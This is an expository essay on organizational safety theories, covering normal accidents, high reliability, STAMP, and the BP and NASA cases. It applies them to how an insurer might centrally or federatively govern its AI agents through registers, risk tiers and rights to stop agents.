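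Authority to shut down the reactor would not have helped either. The reactor had shut down within seconds, but its fuel kept producing heat, and the damage came afterwards.

A more serious weakness of Three Mile Island as a model case is that, by Perrow's own account, people at all levels of the company had not tried very hard to prevent accidents. He argued that an accident would have happened eventually even if they had, but this case cannot show whether he was right.

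### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used formerly classified archives to study how the US military handled its nuclear weapons during the Cold War. This case favoured the high-reliability school. If good organization could prevent accidents anywhere, it should have done so here, because the military had money, strict discipline and intensive training, and everyone involved had a strong reason to avoid an accident.

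Sagan's study of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 describes two false alarms in which small, otherwise harmless events combined in a way that nobody had planned for. On 25 October, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. The wrong alarm went off at an air base in Wisconsin, indicating that war might have begun. Pilots rushed to their aircraft, and an official had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, staff at a radar station detected an object near Cuba, in fact a satellite, just as someone loaded a test tape that simulated a Soviet attack. They reported a real attack and discovered the mistake only when no explosion followed.

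A different kind of near miss occurred at the base at Vandenberg, California, where crews were fitting nuclear warheads to missiles but kept one missile aside for a test scheduled before the crisis. As Sagan recounts in a passage reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), the base launched it at four in the morning on 26 October without the leaders in Washington knowing. Soviet observers could have taken the launch for the start of an attack. The base had received approval for the launch before the crisis, and nobody had reconsidered it.

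These cases support different sides of the argument about authority. At Vandenberg, a local unit continued its routine because it did not see, or did not act on, what the launch might mean in the wider crisis. On the Wisconsin runway, someone on the spot halted a response that the warning system had set off. Borrie (2014), in *A Limit to Safety*, a paper for the United Nations disarmament research institute, cites many other cases in which only one person's judgement, against what the system indicated, prevented nuclear use. A defender of frontline discretion could use these cases too, but Sagan argues that an organization cannot count on such a person being there every time.

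Political leaders had demanded that the military always be able to strike at a moment's notice and never have a serious accident, and measures that serve one demand can undermine the other. Sagan therefore did not blame the military for incompetence. In his closing pages, which Milan quotes in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he concluded that the military had been less successful than people knew but more successful than they should have expected.

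### How safeguards can cause accidents

High-reliability researchers regard duplication as a source of safety, such as having a dozen people listen to the arresting gear settings on an aircraft carrier. Sagan found that duplication can also do harm. His conference abstract *Limits of safety* explains that adding safety devices to a complex organization often creates hidden common-mode failures.

In January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule Air Base in Greenland and contaminated the area with plutonium. The bomber was there as a safeguard. According to the National Security Archive's *Greenland "Green Light"*, its crew was secretly monitoring the base's early-warning radar so that, if the radar went silent, they could tell commanders whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it. If the crash had set off the bombs, the explosion could have destroyed both the radar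 and the bomber, which would have looked to commanders much like a Soviet attack.

*Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* notes that other safety systems prevented a nuclear explosion in several accidents, and that the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air the day after the Thule crash. Safeguards can therefore help, although the evidence shows that an extra one may add risks of its own.

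Adding guards can lower the risk of a loss at first and then raise it. Suppose each guard misses an intruder 10% of the time, independently of the others, and has a 0.1% chance of being a traitor who causes the loss himself. When an intruder comes, the chance of a loss is about 10.1% with one guard, 1.2% with two and 0.4% with three. A fourth guard raises the chance very slightly, because he prevents almost no further intrusions but is one more possible traitor. With five guards, it is about 0.5%.

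Sagan later described two other ways duplication can backfire. People may work less carefully because they expect a colleague to catch the problem, or take more risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation of a security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. A simulation can show that the reasoning is consistent, but not how often real guards behave this way.

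### Secrecy and blame

An organization might still become safer by learning from each near miss, as the carrier crews did through their procedures and sea stories, but Sagan found that the nuclear organizations often failed to learn. Official histories left out crashes of aircraft carrying nuclear weapons. Secrecy kept outsiders from asking questions and kept one part of the military from learning what had happened in another.

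Organizations also had their own interests. Borrie describes how the US Air Force resisted extra safety measures for nuclear warheads in the 1970s. Scientists at the Sandia laboratory had proposed the measures, but the Air Force wanted to spend its budget on new weapons. A unit that reports its own near miss may lose money or standing, while others get most of the benefit.

Investigators can stop too early once they have someone to blame. In November 1979, screens at the headquarters of NORAD, the North American air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Software for testing the computers had somehow got into the live warning display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. Press reports based on Pentagon briefings said that an employee had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion.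 An organization can retrain an employee who loads the wrong tape, but it has to assume that a fault nobody can explain may happen again. Seven months later, a failed computer chip produced another false report of a massive attack.

Perrow saw the same habit in industry, where investigators generally blame the operators first, which spares the company from redesigning the system. Investigators also look for unusual conditions at the accident site but rarely check how many other sites had the same conditions and no accident, so they can mistake an ordinary condition for the cause and miss whatever was different.

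### Perrow's remedies

Perrow thought some accidents were inevitable, but he also gave practical advice on making them rarer. His *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (1999) recommends breaking a complex, tightly coupled system into separate units joined by links that people monitor. The units would lose some efficiency, but a failure would have fewer ways to spread, and staff would know where to look for it. This approach changes the system instead of fitting a structure of authority to it. Once the units are loosely coupled, they can safely have more freedom.

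He also wanted designers to build in safeguards from the start, because later additions cause a disproportionate share of accidents. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of a 1966 accident at the Fermi reactor in Michigan. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

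Other recommendations concern people. An organization should assign particular employees to be sceptical and work out worst cases, so that raising doubts does not depend on someone's courage. It should reward staff for reporting errors. Perrow thought it most important to give outsiders a larger part in investigating accidents and deciding what to change, since a network of independent organizations is harder to mislead than a single internal office. He expected secret organizations to be the least willing to adopt these recommendations, which fits Sagan's findings.

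Perrow went further for systems that could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas, arguing that society should redesign them to be more linear and loosely coupled, sharply reduce their scale, or abandon them. In his encyclopedia article, he suggests moving pools of spent nuclear fuel away from the reactors, since engineering does not require them to be next to each other. He also suggests making companies bear the full cost of the risks they take. His advice to abandon a technology rests on the size of the possible harm as well as on the grid. An insurer whose agents sometimes cancel the wrong policy would have reason to separate the agents or slow them down, but little reason on these grounds to give them up.

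### Can anyone test the theory?

A theory that calls accidents inevitable without saying when they will happen is hard to refute, because its supporters can count each accident as confirmation and say after each decade without one that it has yet to come. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that Sagan's near misses fit either normal accident theory or high reliability theory, since readers can credit the military's luck or its defences.

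A long period without accidents does not prove that a structure has removed the risk. Leveson and colleagues note that no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. But if the chance of such an accident were 1% a year, there would be a 55% chance of getting through 60 years without one, so someone who accepts only actual disasters as evidence of risk may have to wait a very long time.

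The grid is also hard to apply. Perrow listed many features that make a system complex or tightly coupled but gave no scale for measuring them. He also rated whole industries, even though two plants in the same industry can have very different designs. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, he admitted that he might have inferred some ratings from a rough idea of how often accidents happened. If he did, using the grid to explain those accidents would be circular. Podvig (2014), who thinks the theory fits the command of nuclear weapons, complains that people often apply it arbitrarily to any sufficiently complicated system.

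Leveson and colleagues compared the grid with accident records and found a poor match. Commercial aircraft are in the most dangerous cell but rarely crash, while mining is lower on the chart and has a long history of deaths. They also count refineries and chemical plants as manufacturing with a bad record, although Perrow's grid lists chemical plants separately, among the dangerous systems. Perrow's defenders can reply that he was predicting system accidents, not all accidents, and that he attributed most mining disasters to failed components. That is fair, but someone then has to decide after each accident which kind it was. If that person already knows how complex the system is supposed to be, the argument becomes circular again.

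A better test would measure complexity and coupling from the design of each plant, before looking at its accidents, and compare plants that handle similar hazards. Wolf and Berniker attempted this in the petroleum industry in 1999. According to Perrow's encyclopedia article, they measured both properties effectively and their results supported and extended his theory, though Perrow was not a neutral judge. Even a strong link between complexity and accidents would show only that complexity raises the risk, which Leveson and colleagues accept. It would leave open whether some organization could bring the risk close to zero.

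Perrow revised his view when events went against it. Before 1 January 2000, many people feared that computers unable to handle the new date would fail together and cause disasters. Many systems failed, but the failures stayed isolated, partly because of extensive repairs beforehand. Perrow concluded that the world was also less tightly coupled than many had thought, and that his theory suited single, hard-wired systems, such as a nuclear plant or an aircraft, better than it suited the loose networks connecting them. When one part of such a network fails, people often find another way to get things done, including ways that no engineer planned.

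## The case for a strong central safety authority

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agrees with Perrow that complexity and tight coupling make accidents more likely, but not that they make accidents inevitable, because engineers choose how complex and tightly coupled a system will be. She and her colleagues think an organization can keep the risk low if someone looks at the whole system and has the power to limit what its parts may do. Investigators of accidents at the oil company BP and the space agency NASA concluded that safety staff need a line of authority separate from the managers responsible for output and cost.

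### Accidents in which every part works

In 1999 NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed even though its legs, software and engines had all worked as specified. The legs unfolded during the descent and produced a stray signal, which was normal. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines too early.

Leveson and colleagues use this case to distinguish reliability from safety. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses. For example, a chemical plant that produces its chemicals without interruption but poisons its neighbours is reliable but unsafe.

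People's decisions can combine in the same way. In March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The engineer Jens Rasmussen traced the accident to decisions about the ship's design, the harbour's design, the cargo, the passengers, the timetable and the ship's operation. The people who made these decisions did not know how they would interact, so each decision could be correct given what that person knew and still contribute to the accident. The ferry is a less clear example than the spacecraft, because someone should have closed the doors, but the earlier decisions help explain why one omission was enough to capsize the ship.

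At the insurer with 600 agents, the wrong cancellation could happen even if no agent misread a letter. Suppose motor claims lets its agent record a temporary foreign address for customers on long trips, so letters reach them. Household insurance lets its agent cancel cover when a customer's address is abroad, because the company does not insure homes that people have left. Both rules are sensible and both agents follow them exactly, so a test of either agent alone would find nothing wrong, but a customer who spends three months in Spain loses her home cover.

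Dulac and colleagues conclude that safety has to be managed from the top down. A person can hardly judge whether a decision is safe if its safety depends on what people in other departments are deciding.

### What carriers and air traffic control had in their favour

Researchers studying high-reliability organizations had found some in which junior staff made safety decisions well. Leveson and colleagues reply that designers had first made those systems forgiving. In air traffic control, designers divided the airspace into sectors, limited how controllers hand an aircraft from one sector to the next, and kept aircraft far enough apart to give a controller time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can usually delay a landing or send the aircraft elsewhere. In such systems, one person's decision rarely causes trouble for someone else.

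These organizations also knew almost everything about their technology, as La Porte and Consolini had themselves reported. Air traffic control, for example, had hardly changed in 30 years. NASA, by contrast, kept flying the space shuttle for two decades without fully understanding why foam was breaking off its fuel tank. A company whose supplier replaces the model behind its agents every few months is more like NASA with the shuttle than like the crew of an aircraft carrier.

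Aircraft carrier crews also faced little conflict between safety and other goals, since in peacetime they could cancel flights in bad weather and lose little. NASA, by contrast, gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a space station deadline.

Leveson and colleagues also stress that junior crew on an aircraft carrier may abort a landing but not order one. Aborting is almost always safe because there is little other traffic nearby, so the sailor does not need to know what is happening elsewhere. At a busy airport, pilots who aborted a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Leveson and colleagues still want pilots to be free to abort, but only people with authority over the whole airport can make this safe, for example by changing the take-off procedures.

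Dulac and colleagues also attack the definition of a high-reliability organization. Roberts had proposed counting an organization as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues argue that almost any hazardous business would pass this test, because one can imagine a disaster at any second of the day. They would instead compare accident rates for the same activity over the same period, and they say carrier landings have a fairly high accident rate by that standard, though they give no figures.

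This shows that local decisions on the carriers worked under favourable conditions, not that they did harm. Leveson and colleagues accept that frontline staff must sometimes decide alone because there is no time to ask. They think this is safe if designers have separated the parts of the system, if staff have practised a response planned for the whole system, or if staff can see enough of the system to judge for themselves.

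### Alternatives to redundancy

Leveson and her colleagues argue that Perrow gave up too early. They read him as saying that every safeguard adds complexity and so creates new ways to fail. They think this is a fair criticism of redundancy, the use of duplicate parts or checks.

But redundancy is only one way to make a system safer, and they consider it among the least effective and most expensive. Engineers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary connections between parts, or shape plugs so that the wrong ones will not fit together. They can install an interlock, such as a switch that cuts the power when someone opens the door to a high-voltage source. Many of these measures make the system simpler. Engineers also do not have to predict every accident, since lifeboats are useful whatever makes a ship sink.

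This criticism fits *Normal Accidents* better than Perrow's later work, which also recommended separating the parts of dangerous systems. The remaining disagreement is about efficiency. Both sides accept that simpler designs are often less efficient, but Leveson and colleagues regard such trade-offs as ordinary engineering.

A second agent that checks cancellations would give the insurer redundancy, but taking away the household agent's power to cancel policies would remove the hazard itself. A central authority could require the household unit to make this change. The unit has little reason to volunteer, because it would lose a fast process and the accident being prevented starts in motor claims.

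### Safety as control and feedback

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes), is based on safety constraints. These are limits on how the parts of a system may behave together, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. In this model, an accident happens when the organization fails to enforce a constraint, whether or not any part has broken.

Enforcement runs through a chain of levels, from lawmakers and regulators through company management to the people and machines that do the work. Each level sends policies, standards and resources to the level below and receives incident reports and risk assessments from it. The person or program in control at each level acts on a process model, which represents the current state of the thing being controlled. Many accidents happen because that model is wrong.

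The insurer might adopt a rule that no agent cancels a policy until the customer has confirmed. Senior management would approve the rule and pay for it, the central function would write it into the company's standards, and the household unit would build it into its software. Each week the unit would report how many cancellations went through without confirmation. If those reports stopped and nobody asked why, the central function could keep believing the rule was working.

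A similar loss of feedback contributed to an outbreak in Walkerton, Ontario, where contaminated drinking water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The province had closed the government laboratory that tested the water. The private laboratories that replaced it did not have to report bacteria to the responsible ministries, so officials believed the water was cleaner than it was.

Dividing control can cause accidents. When two people are responsible for the same process, each may assume the other has acted, or they may give conflicting instructions. A company that splits authority over agents between a central function and its units faces the same risk, which is greatest where their responsibilities overlap.

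Controls can also weaken over time, as Dulac and colleagues found in the shuttle programme. Safety work delayed launches, so managers under pressure to launch gave it less priority. No accident followed for a while, which made the cuts look harmless and encouraged more of them. One remedy Dulac and colleagues suggest is an outside body that enforces safety standards managers cannot relax when they fall behind schedule.

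STAMP does not itself require a powerful head office, because control in Leveson's sense includes shared values as well as orders. So the common training that Weick recommended would count as control. But somebody has to be responsible for each constraint that covers several units, and that person needs information from all of them. No single unit can do this for the others, so in most companies the job would go to a central function.

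Leveson and her colleagues have applied STAMP to the shuttle programme, missile defence and outpatient surgery at a Boston hospital. In a simulation of NASA's plans to return people to the Moon, attempts to speed up development made the design much less safe and shortened the schedule by less than 2%, because haste led to more rework. These applications show that analysts can use STAMP on real organizations. They do not compare accident rates in organizations that use it with rates in those that do not, so the case for it still rests mainly on argument.

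### BP before and after Deepwater Horizon

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial accidents, gives a second reason for central authority. Even a local manager with all the necessary information may put production first, because the manager's superiors reward it.

In March 2005 an explosion and fire at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people, according to O'Reilly's *BP Texas City*. A panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker found that BP had given its refinery managers wide discretion without clearly defining what it expected them to do to prevent major accidents. Head office did check whether each unit met its cost-cutting targets, according to Engineers Ireland's *Texas City refinery explosion*. The article also cites Hopkins's advice to judge what a company values by what it centralizes. McDonald's centralizes quality control, while BP centralized financial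 performance.

Five years later a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The accident killed 11 people and released nearly five million barrels of oil, according to an MIT Sloan case study (2024).

*How do organizational structures impact operational safety?* (Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo, 2020) summarizes Hopkins's analysis of BP's structure at the time. BP was among the most decentralized large oil companies. Engineers proposed safer practices to the local manager, who immediately weighed them against production and cost. No senior engineer higher up assessed the proposals on technical grounds. Experts at head office wrote guidelines but did not check how sites applied them.

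BP then set up a safety and operational risk function with its own reporting line to the top of the company. Its specialists work inside the operating units and have defined rights to intervene in technical and operational decisions. Understanding Society's *Safety culture or safety behavior?* (2018) quotes Hopkins as saying that the voices of safety at BP are now "heard loud and clear in the boardroom". His remark describes their influence but doesn't show whether safety improved. Two accidents at one company also cannot show that decentralization caused them. Testing that would require comparing BP with similar companies, or its own accident record before and after the change.

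Monteiro and colleagues found more direct evidence at another oil and gas company, which they studied in 2016 and 2017. Two of its production facilities had the same kind of safety system. The first had two pumps and needed one to work, and the second had three and needed two. Both had to take their spare pump out of service for repair. Staff at the first facility recognized that the risk had risen and paid for an expensive temporary backup. Staff at the second filled in a form, decided that nothing had changed, and kept operating for almost two months until the regulator shut the facility down.

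A calculation suggests that the second facility was in more danger. Suppose each pump has a 1% chance of failing when needed, independently of the others. Without the spare, the chance that the system fails rises from 0.01% to 1% at the first facility and from about 0.03% to 2% at the second. The staff who took no precautions therefore faced about twice the risk of those who did. Specialists at head office could have told them this, but the company's structure did not require anyone to consult them.

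The company had central safety experts, but they could only advise. Each unit's safety manager reported to the head of that unit, with a weaker "dotted line" to the centre. Some units that disliked one central expert's answer asked another. In a different case, a local team made its own assessment of the risk of departing from a technical standard that the company's senior engineers had written, and the episode ended in an accident that severely injured two operators. Yet the company had fully centralized human resources, partly to save money, and the units' personnel managers reported to head office. By Hopkins's test, the company cared more about consistent personnel management than about consistent safety.

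Hopkins also doubts that a company can rely on shared culture, as Weick proposed. He thinks it is nearly impossible to change how people think, but possible to set up a structure that checks what they do. Campaigns had little effect on seat belt use, for example, but fines increased it. An oil company with few everyday injuries may still be close to a blowout, so Hopkins also wants companies to track the events that typically precede their worst accident. For a blowout, these include failed cementing and sudden flows of fluid into the well.

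### Columbia and the independent technical authority

In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people on board. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had struck its left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) held that NASA's structure and culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

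NASA headquarters set safety policy and left each programme to carry it out, an arrangement close to federated oversight. Programmes also paid for their own safety services, so the safety experts depended for their jobs on the managers they were checking. One official held posts in the shuttle programme, at the Johnson Space Center and for headquarters, and had to give an independent assessment of his own work. NASA told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, but the board found this was not true in practice.

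After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission called for an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and most safety staff still depended on the programmes for money. Reviews in 1990 and 1999 found the same lack of independence.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for schedules or costs. It would set technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and confirm that a shuttle was ready to launch. Only the authority could grant a waiver, which is permission to fly without meeting a standard. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted in a news report by Warwick.

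The board took its models mainly from the US Navy. Crews run the reactors on nuclear-powered ships, but a separate organization sets their operating limits. The Navy had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Another Navy programme, SUBSAFE, protects submarines from flooding and rarely grants exceptions. The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. About 2.9% of the launches it checked failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches.

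These comparisons have the same weakness as the carrier studies, because the board chose organizations that already had good records. Military and commercial launches may also differ in many ways besides the independent check. Leveson and colleagues admire SUBSAFE but warn that it would be hard to copy. It deals with one hazard, the Navy cannot go bankrupt, and safety rarely conflicts with performance because a flooded submarine cannot complete its mission.

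NASA set up an independent technical authority, and the group that reviewed its preparations to fly again judged that NASA had met the intent of the board's management recommendations, according to SpaceRef. The shuttle then flew 22 more missions without losing a crew. This is weak evidence that the reform worked, because NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it had about a two in three chance of completing 22 flights safely even if nothing had improved.

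### When central review becomes a bottleneck

Critics of central authority can draw much of their case from the Columbia investigation. NASA ran shuttle missions centrally. Engineers studying the foam strike asked for pictures of the damaged wing, and programme managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. Their briefing took 40 minutes, and the managers in charge of the mission heard a three-minute version. The estimate that the debris was 640 times larger than anything in the test data appeared in the last line of one slide. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that information gets shorter and simpler as it moves up a hierarchy, and that warnings can disappear on the way.

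Defenders of central authority can reply that those managers were responsible for the schedule, while an independent technical authority would not be. That reply addresses the managers' motives but not their distance from the work, because an independent official who sees only a three-minute summary may also miss the danger.

Central review can be slow too. Monteiro and colleagues, who favour more centralization, acknowledge that senior managers can become overloaded when every decision goes to the top. The corporate safety division of the company they studied had only one expert doing technical work on major accidents, and that person had an impossible workload.

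Delays can grow suddenly. Suppose the insurer's central function must review every significant change to an agent and can handle ten requests a day. If each of the 600 agents changes once every 65 working days, about 9.2 requests arrive each day. In a standard queueing model, where requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, the average time from request to decision is 1 / (10 − 9.2), or about 1.3 days. With 640 agents it is about 6.5 days, so 7% more agents makes the wait five times as long. With 660 agents, requests arrive faster than the reviewers can handle them, and the backlog keeps growing.

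People who cannot wait in a queue for approval find ways around it, and at NASA the official way was a waiver. The shuttle had 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review. Some engineers also worked outside official channels, simulating a landing with blown tyres after hours because they were reluctant to raise the concern formally.

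A unit at the insurer might give new tasks to an approved agent instead of registering another one. The central function's records would then become less accurate as its rules became stricter. This is a serious problem for Leveson's approach in particular, because a controller with a false picture of the system cannot enforce its constraints.

A central authority is also exposed to pressure from senior management. BP introduced a new company-wide operating system while ordering a 25% cut in maintenance spending, according to the trade publication Control Global. A safety office independent of the units still depends on the chief executive for its budget and staff. If senior management weakens it, every unit loses protection at once. Outside standards can help, as Dulac and colleagues suggest, provided the regulator has the expertise to enforce them.

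Distance is easier to reduce. BP placed its safety specialists inside the operating units but had them report to the centre, and the Navy's reactor organization regularly moves key headquarters staff into field positions. Both methods need enough experts to cover every unit, which would be expensive for an insurer with 40 units. Neither would shorten the queue if every decision still had to go to head office. To shorten it, the insurer would have to hire more reviewers or let its specialists and units settle some requests themselves.

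## The case for central rules with local operation, and how companies practise it

Many companies have a central body write the rules and let units run their own agents within them, so that requests don't pile up at head office. Advisers call this a federated or hub-and-spoke model, with the central body as the hub and the units as the spokes. In *Managing AI agent sprawl across business units*, a design from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, the hub is a council that sets standards and keeps a list of every agent. Each unit appoints someone to sit on the council and answer for the unit's compliance, but builds and runs its agents at its own pace.

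The main argument for this division is that the centre and the units know different things. In CustomerThink's *The Governance Trap in Cross-System Agent Orchestration*, the consultant Thomas Wieberneit argues that software checking agents across all of a company's systems can detect that an agent called the accounting system and had permission to do so, but not whether the transaction broke a business rule that only the finance department knows. He would therefore give each decision to whoever knows enough to make it safely. A central coordinator would check identities, keep the audit trail and enforce policy where work passes from one system to another, while each department would judge whether an action made sense in its own business.

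The division also gives people less reason to break the rules. AWS tells the central team to make the approved route faster than any way around it, because otherwise teams will build agents without telling anyone. Gartner (2026), a research firm that advises IT managers, expects teams to do the same when companies respond to the spread of agents by blocking them.

### What the centre keeps

The central team has to know which agents exist, so it keeps a register of each agent's purpose, owner, permissions and current version. The consultancy BCG recommends software that automatically adds each agent to the register when it goes live and closes the entry when the agent is retired. A register that relies on people filling in forms is likely to go out of date.

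Each agent also needs its own identity, meaning an account for logging in to other systems, so that its actions are logged separately and the centre can cut it off by cancelling the account. If an agent borrows an employee's account, the logs show only the employee's name, and nobody can lock out the agent without locking out the employee too. *Federated AI Architectures*, an article by Verbraeken and Robin for the consultancy Deloitte, recommends login credentials that expire quickly and cover only the task at hand. It also recommends that when an agent acts for an employee, the records name both.

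The centre sets minimum controls that no unit may relax, such as a cap on payments. It sorts agents into risk tiers, which determine how much review each needs. It also keeps incident records so that units can learn from each other's mistakes. The units choose what to use agents for, run them and watch the results.

### Sorting agents by risk

According to Gartner (2026), applying the same controls to every agent puts simple agents under so much scrutiny that teams go around it, and powerful agents under too little. Gartner sorts agents into four levels by what they may do alone. At the first level, an agent only reads data and shows the result to the person who asked. At the second, it drafts or recommends, and a person carries out the action. At the third, it acts only after a person approves each action. At the fourth, it acts by itself within set limits, and people review exceptions,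 logs and totals.

AWS sorts agents mainly by how far a failure could reach. An agent needs central review if it can change data outside its own unit, or if its failure could affect another unit or anyone outside the company. AWS also considers autonomy, so a highly autonomous agent inside one unit may need more oversight than a restricted agent that works across several. It describes the need for governance as the product of reach and autonomy but gives no scale for measuring either.

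Tiers could shorten the queue at the insurer with 600 agents. If 240 of them need central review and each changes once every 65 working days, the central team receives about 3.7 requests a day and can handle ten. In the queueing model used earlier, the average time to a decision falls from 1.3 working days to about 75 minutes, assuming an eight-hour day.

This works only if people know which agents can affect other units, and Perrow's theory gives reason to doubt that they do. The manager of the motor-claims agent that records customers' moves abroad would probably put it in a low tier, unaware that its notes can lead the household agent to cancel someone's cover. AWS describes a similar pattern, in which one unit's agent writes to a shared system, another unit's agent acts on outdated data from it, and neither team knows the other agent exists. The insurer can reduce the danger by basing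 the tier on an agent's permissions rather than on its owner's description. Any agent that can write to a customer record used by several units would then need central review, however minor its task.

### The six decision rights at the insurer

In an earlier sketch of a federated insurer, the central function approves every agent that pays out money. AWS's criteria add agents that deal with customers or change shared records. The table divides the six rights more fully on that basis.

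| Right | Central function | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Agents that pay money, deal with customers or change shared records | All other agents, once they are in the register |
| Set limits | Maximum payments, forbidden data and actions that no agent may take | Lower limits and rules specific to its kind of insurance |
| Watch | Patterns across units, unregistered agents and unusual use of permissions | Results of its own agents, such as wrong payments and complaints |
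| Stop | Any agent, by cancelling its identity | Its own agents, at once and without asking |
| Investigate | Failures that involve more than one unit | All other failures, with a report to the common record |
| Answer for harm | Head of the central function, for the common rules and the register | Unit head, for the choice of each agent and its results |

AWS is less specific about stopping agents. It gives the council an emergency switch for events that threaten the whole company and makes units the first to respond to their own incidents, but it does not say whether a unit may switch off its own agent. The insurer should put the answer in writing, because a handler who is unsure of her authority may lose time looking for someone to ask.

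### One claims agent from proposal to retirement

Suppose the household claims unit wants an agent to settle small claims for storm damage. The unit first searches the register, as AWS recommends, to see whether another team has built something similar. It finds that the motor claims team has a tool for reading repair invoices and decides to reuse it. The unit head names a senior handler as the agent's owner.

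The agent will pay customers, so the central function has to approve it. The central function's engineers test the agent's security, and the handlers supply old claims, including some awkward ones, to test how well it judges cover. The central function then gives the agent an identity with permission to read household policies, write to storm claim files and pay up to 500 dollars. The agent has no permission to change an address or cancel a policy, so it cannot do either even if it misreads a letter.

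For the first three months, a handler confirms every payment. Gartner warns that such approvals can become careless when people are tired or short of time, so the owner also rechecks a sample each week. The results are good, and the unit asks to let the agent pay without confirmation. This requires a new central approval because it would raise the agent's autonomy. The central function allows the agent to make payments of up to 200 dollars without confirmation but still requires it for larger ones.

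That winter a handler notices that the agent has been paying for flood damage because customers described the floods as storms. These policies exclude flood damage, so she stops the agent immediately. Her unit finds that the agent's instructions omit the exclusion, adds it, and enters the mistake in the common incident record. The central function sees the entry and warns the commercial property unit, which has copied the instructions.

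Later the unit wants the agent to correct customers' addresses as well. Other units use those addresses, so even this seemingly small request goes back to the central function, which refuses it and has the agent pass address changes to an employee.

Two years later, a new claims system means the agent is no longer needed. Its owner decides to retire it, and the central function cancels its identity and permissions and closes its entry in the register. If the unit stopped using the agent without cancelling these, the agent's account would still work, and an intruder or another program could use it to pay claims.

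### How much control the centre should keep

BCG wants more central control than Deloitte or AWS do. It describes a biopharmaceutical company that governed its hundreds of agents separately on each software platform. The company duplicated work, applied inconsistent standards and could not see its costs. BCG calls this arrangement federated, but the company had no common rules or shared register, which made it closer to fully decentralized. Its problems are therefore weak evidence against a federation that has both.

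BCG's remedy is a control plane, a software layer that sits above every platform and handles identity, registration and permissions for every agent. One central owner has the authority to enforce its standards. Teams can still build on whatever platform they like, starting from templates with the controls already installed. BCG estimates that this cuts setup from weeks to about a day, but does not report whether the company had fewer incidents afterwards.

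Verbraeken and Robin would run low-risk agents that stay inside one business system, such as Salesforce or SAP, on that system's own tools. They would run high-risk agents and those that cross systems on a central platform, where risk, legal and IT teams can monitor them. BCG would block unregistered agents when they try to use a company system. Verbraeken and Robin think it is usually unrealistic to send everything through a central gateway when agents work inside another supplier's software. For those agents, they recommend collecting activity records centrally and using the checkpoints that already control traffic between systems.

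AWS advises most companies to treat central control as temporary. As a unit becomes more capable, the centre moves from approving its agents to monitoring them, and finally only audits them. Companies under strict regulation may keep central control permanently, and the insurer would probably be one of them. In a separate article on AI hubs, BCG also recommends starting with a strong hub and then moving ownership to the units, though its control plane would keep enforcement central after the units had taken over the work.

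AWS suggests, among other signs, that a unit is ready for more freedom when it has gone two quarters without a critical incident and has a registration rate above 90%. Neither is a strong test. If critical incidents happen at random and a unit averages one a year, it has about a 61% chance of going two quarters without one. The company can't calculate the registration rate without knowing how many agents are unregistered.

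These advisers all have a commercial interest in what they recommend. AWS sells computing platforms for building agents, and BCG and Deloitte sell advice on organizing them. Wieberneit makes the same point about software suppliers. SAP, for example, argues that agents acting on SAP data need systems that account for SAP's business rules. He considers the argument sound but notes that it also suits SAP commercially. The advisers' recommendations may still be right, but none of these firms reports comparing accident rates under different arrangements.

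### Which arrangements companies use

Surveys suggest that most companies have some form of hub. *The Chief AI Officer* (Dayaratna, 2026) reports the results of an August 2025 survey in which the research firm IDC asked 894 respondents how their organizations coordinate AI. Microsoft, which sells tools for building and governing agents, sponsored the publication. About 58% had a centre of excellence that worked with business units or functions, and 22% left AI to an office in charge of business transformation. 13% had no coordination, and 7% had given up a formal coordinating function because AI was already part of ordinary work.

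McKinsey's *The state of AI* found that how far companies centralize AI depends on the task. Risk and compliance were fully centralized at 57% of organizations, mixed at 30% and distributed at 13%, while the most common arrangement for putting AI into use was mixed, at 44% (figures from Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). This resembles central rules with local operation, but the question was about AI in general, not about who may approve or stop an agent.

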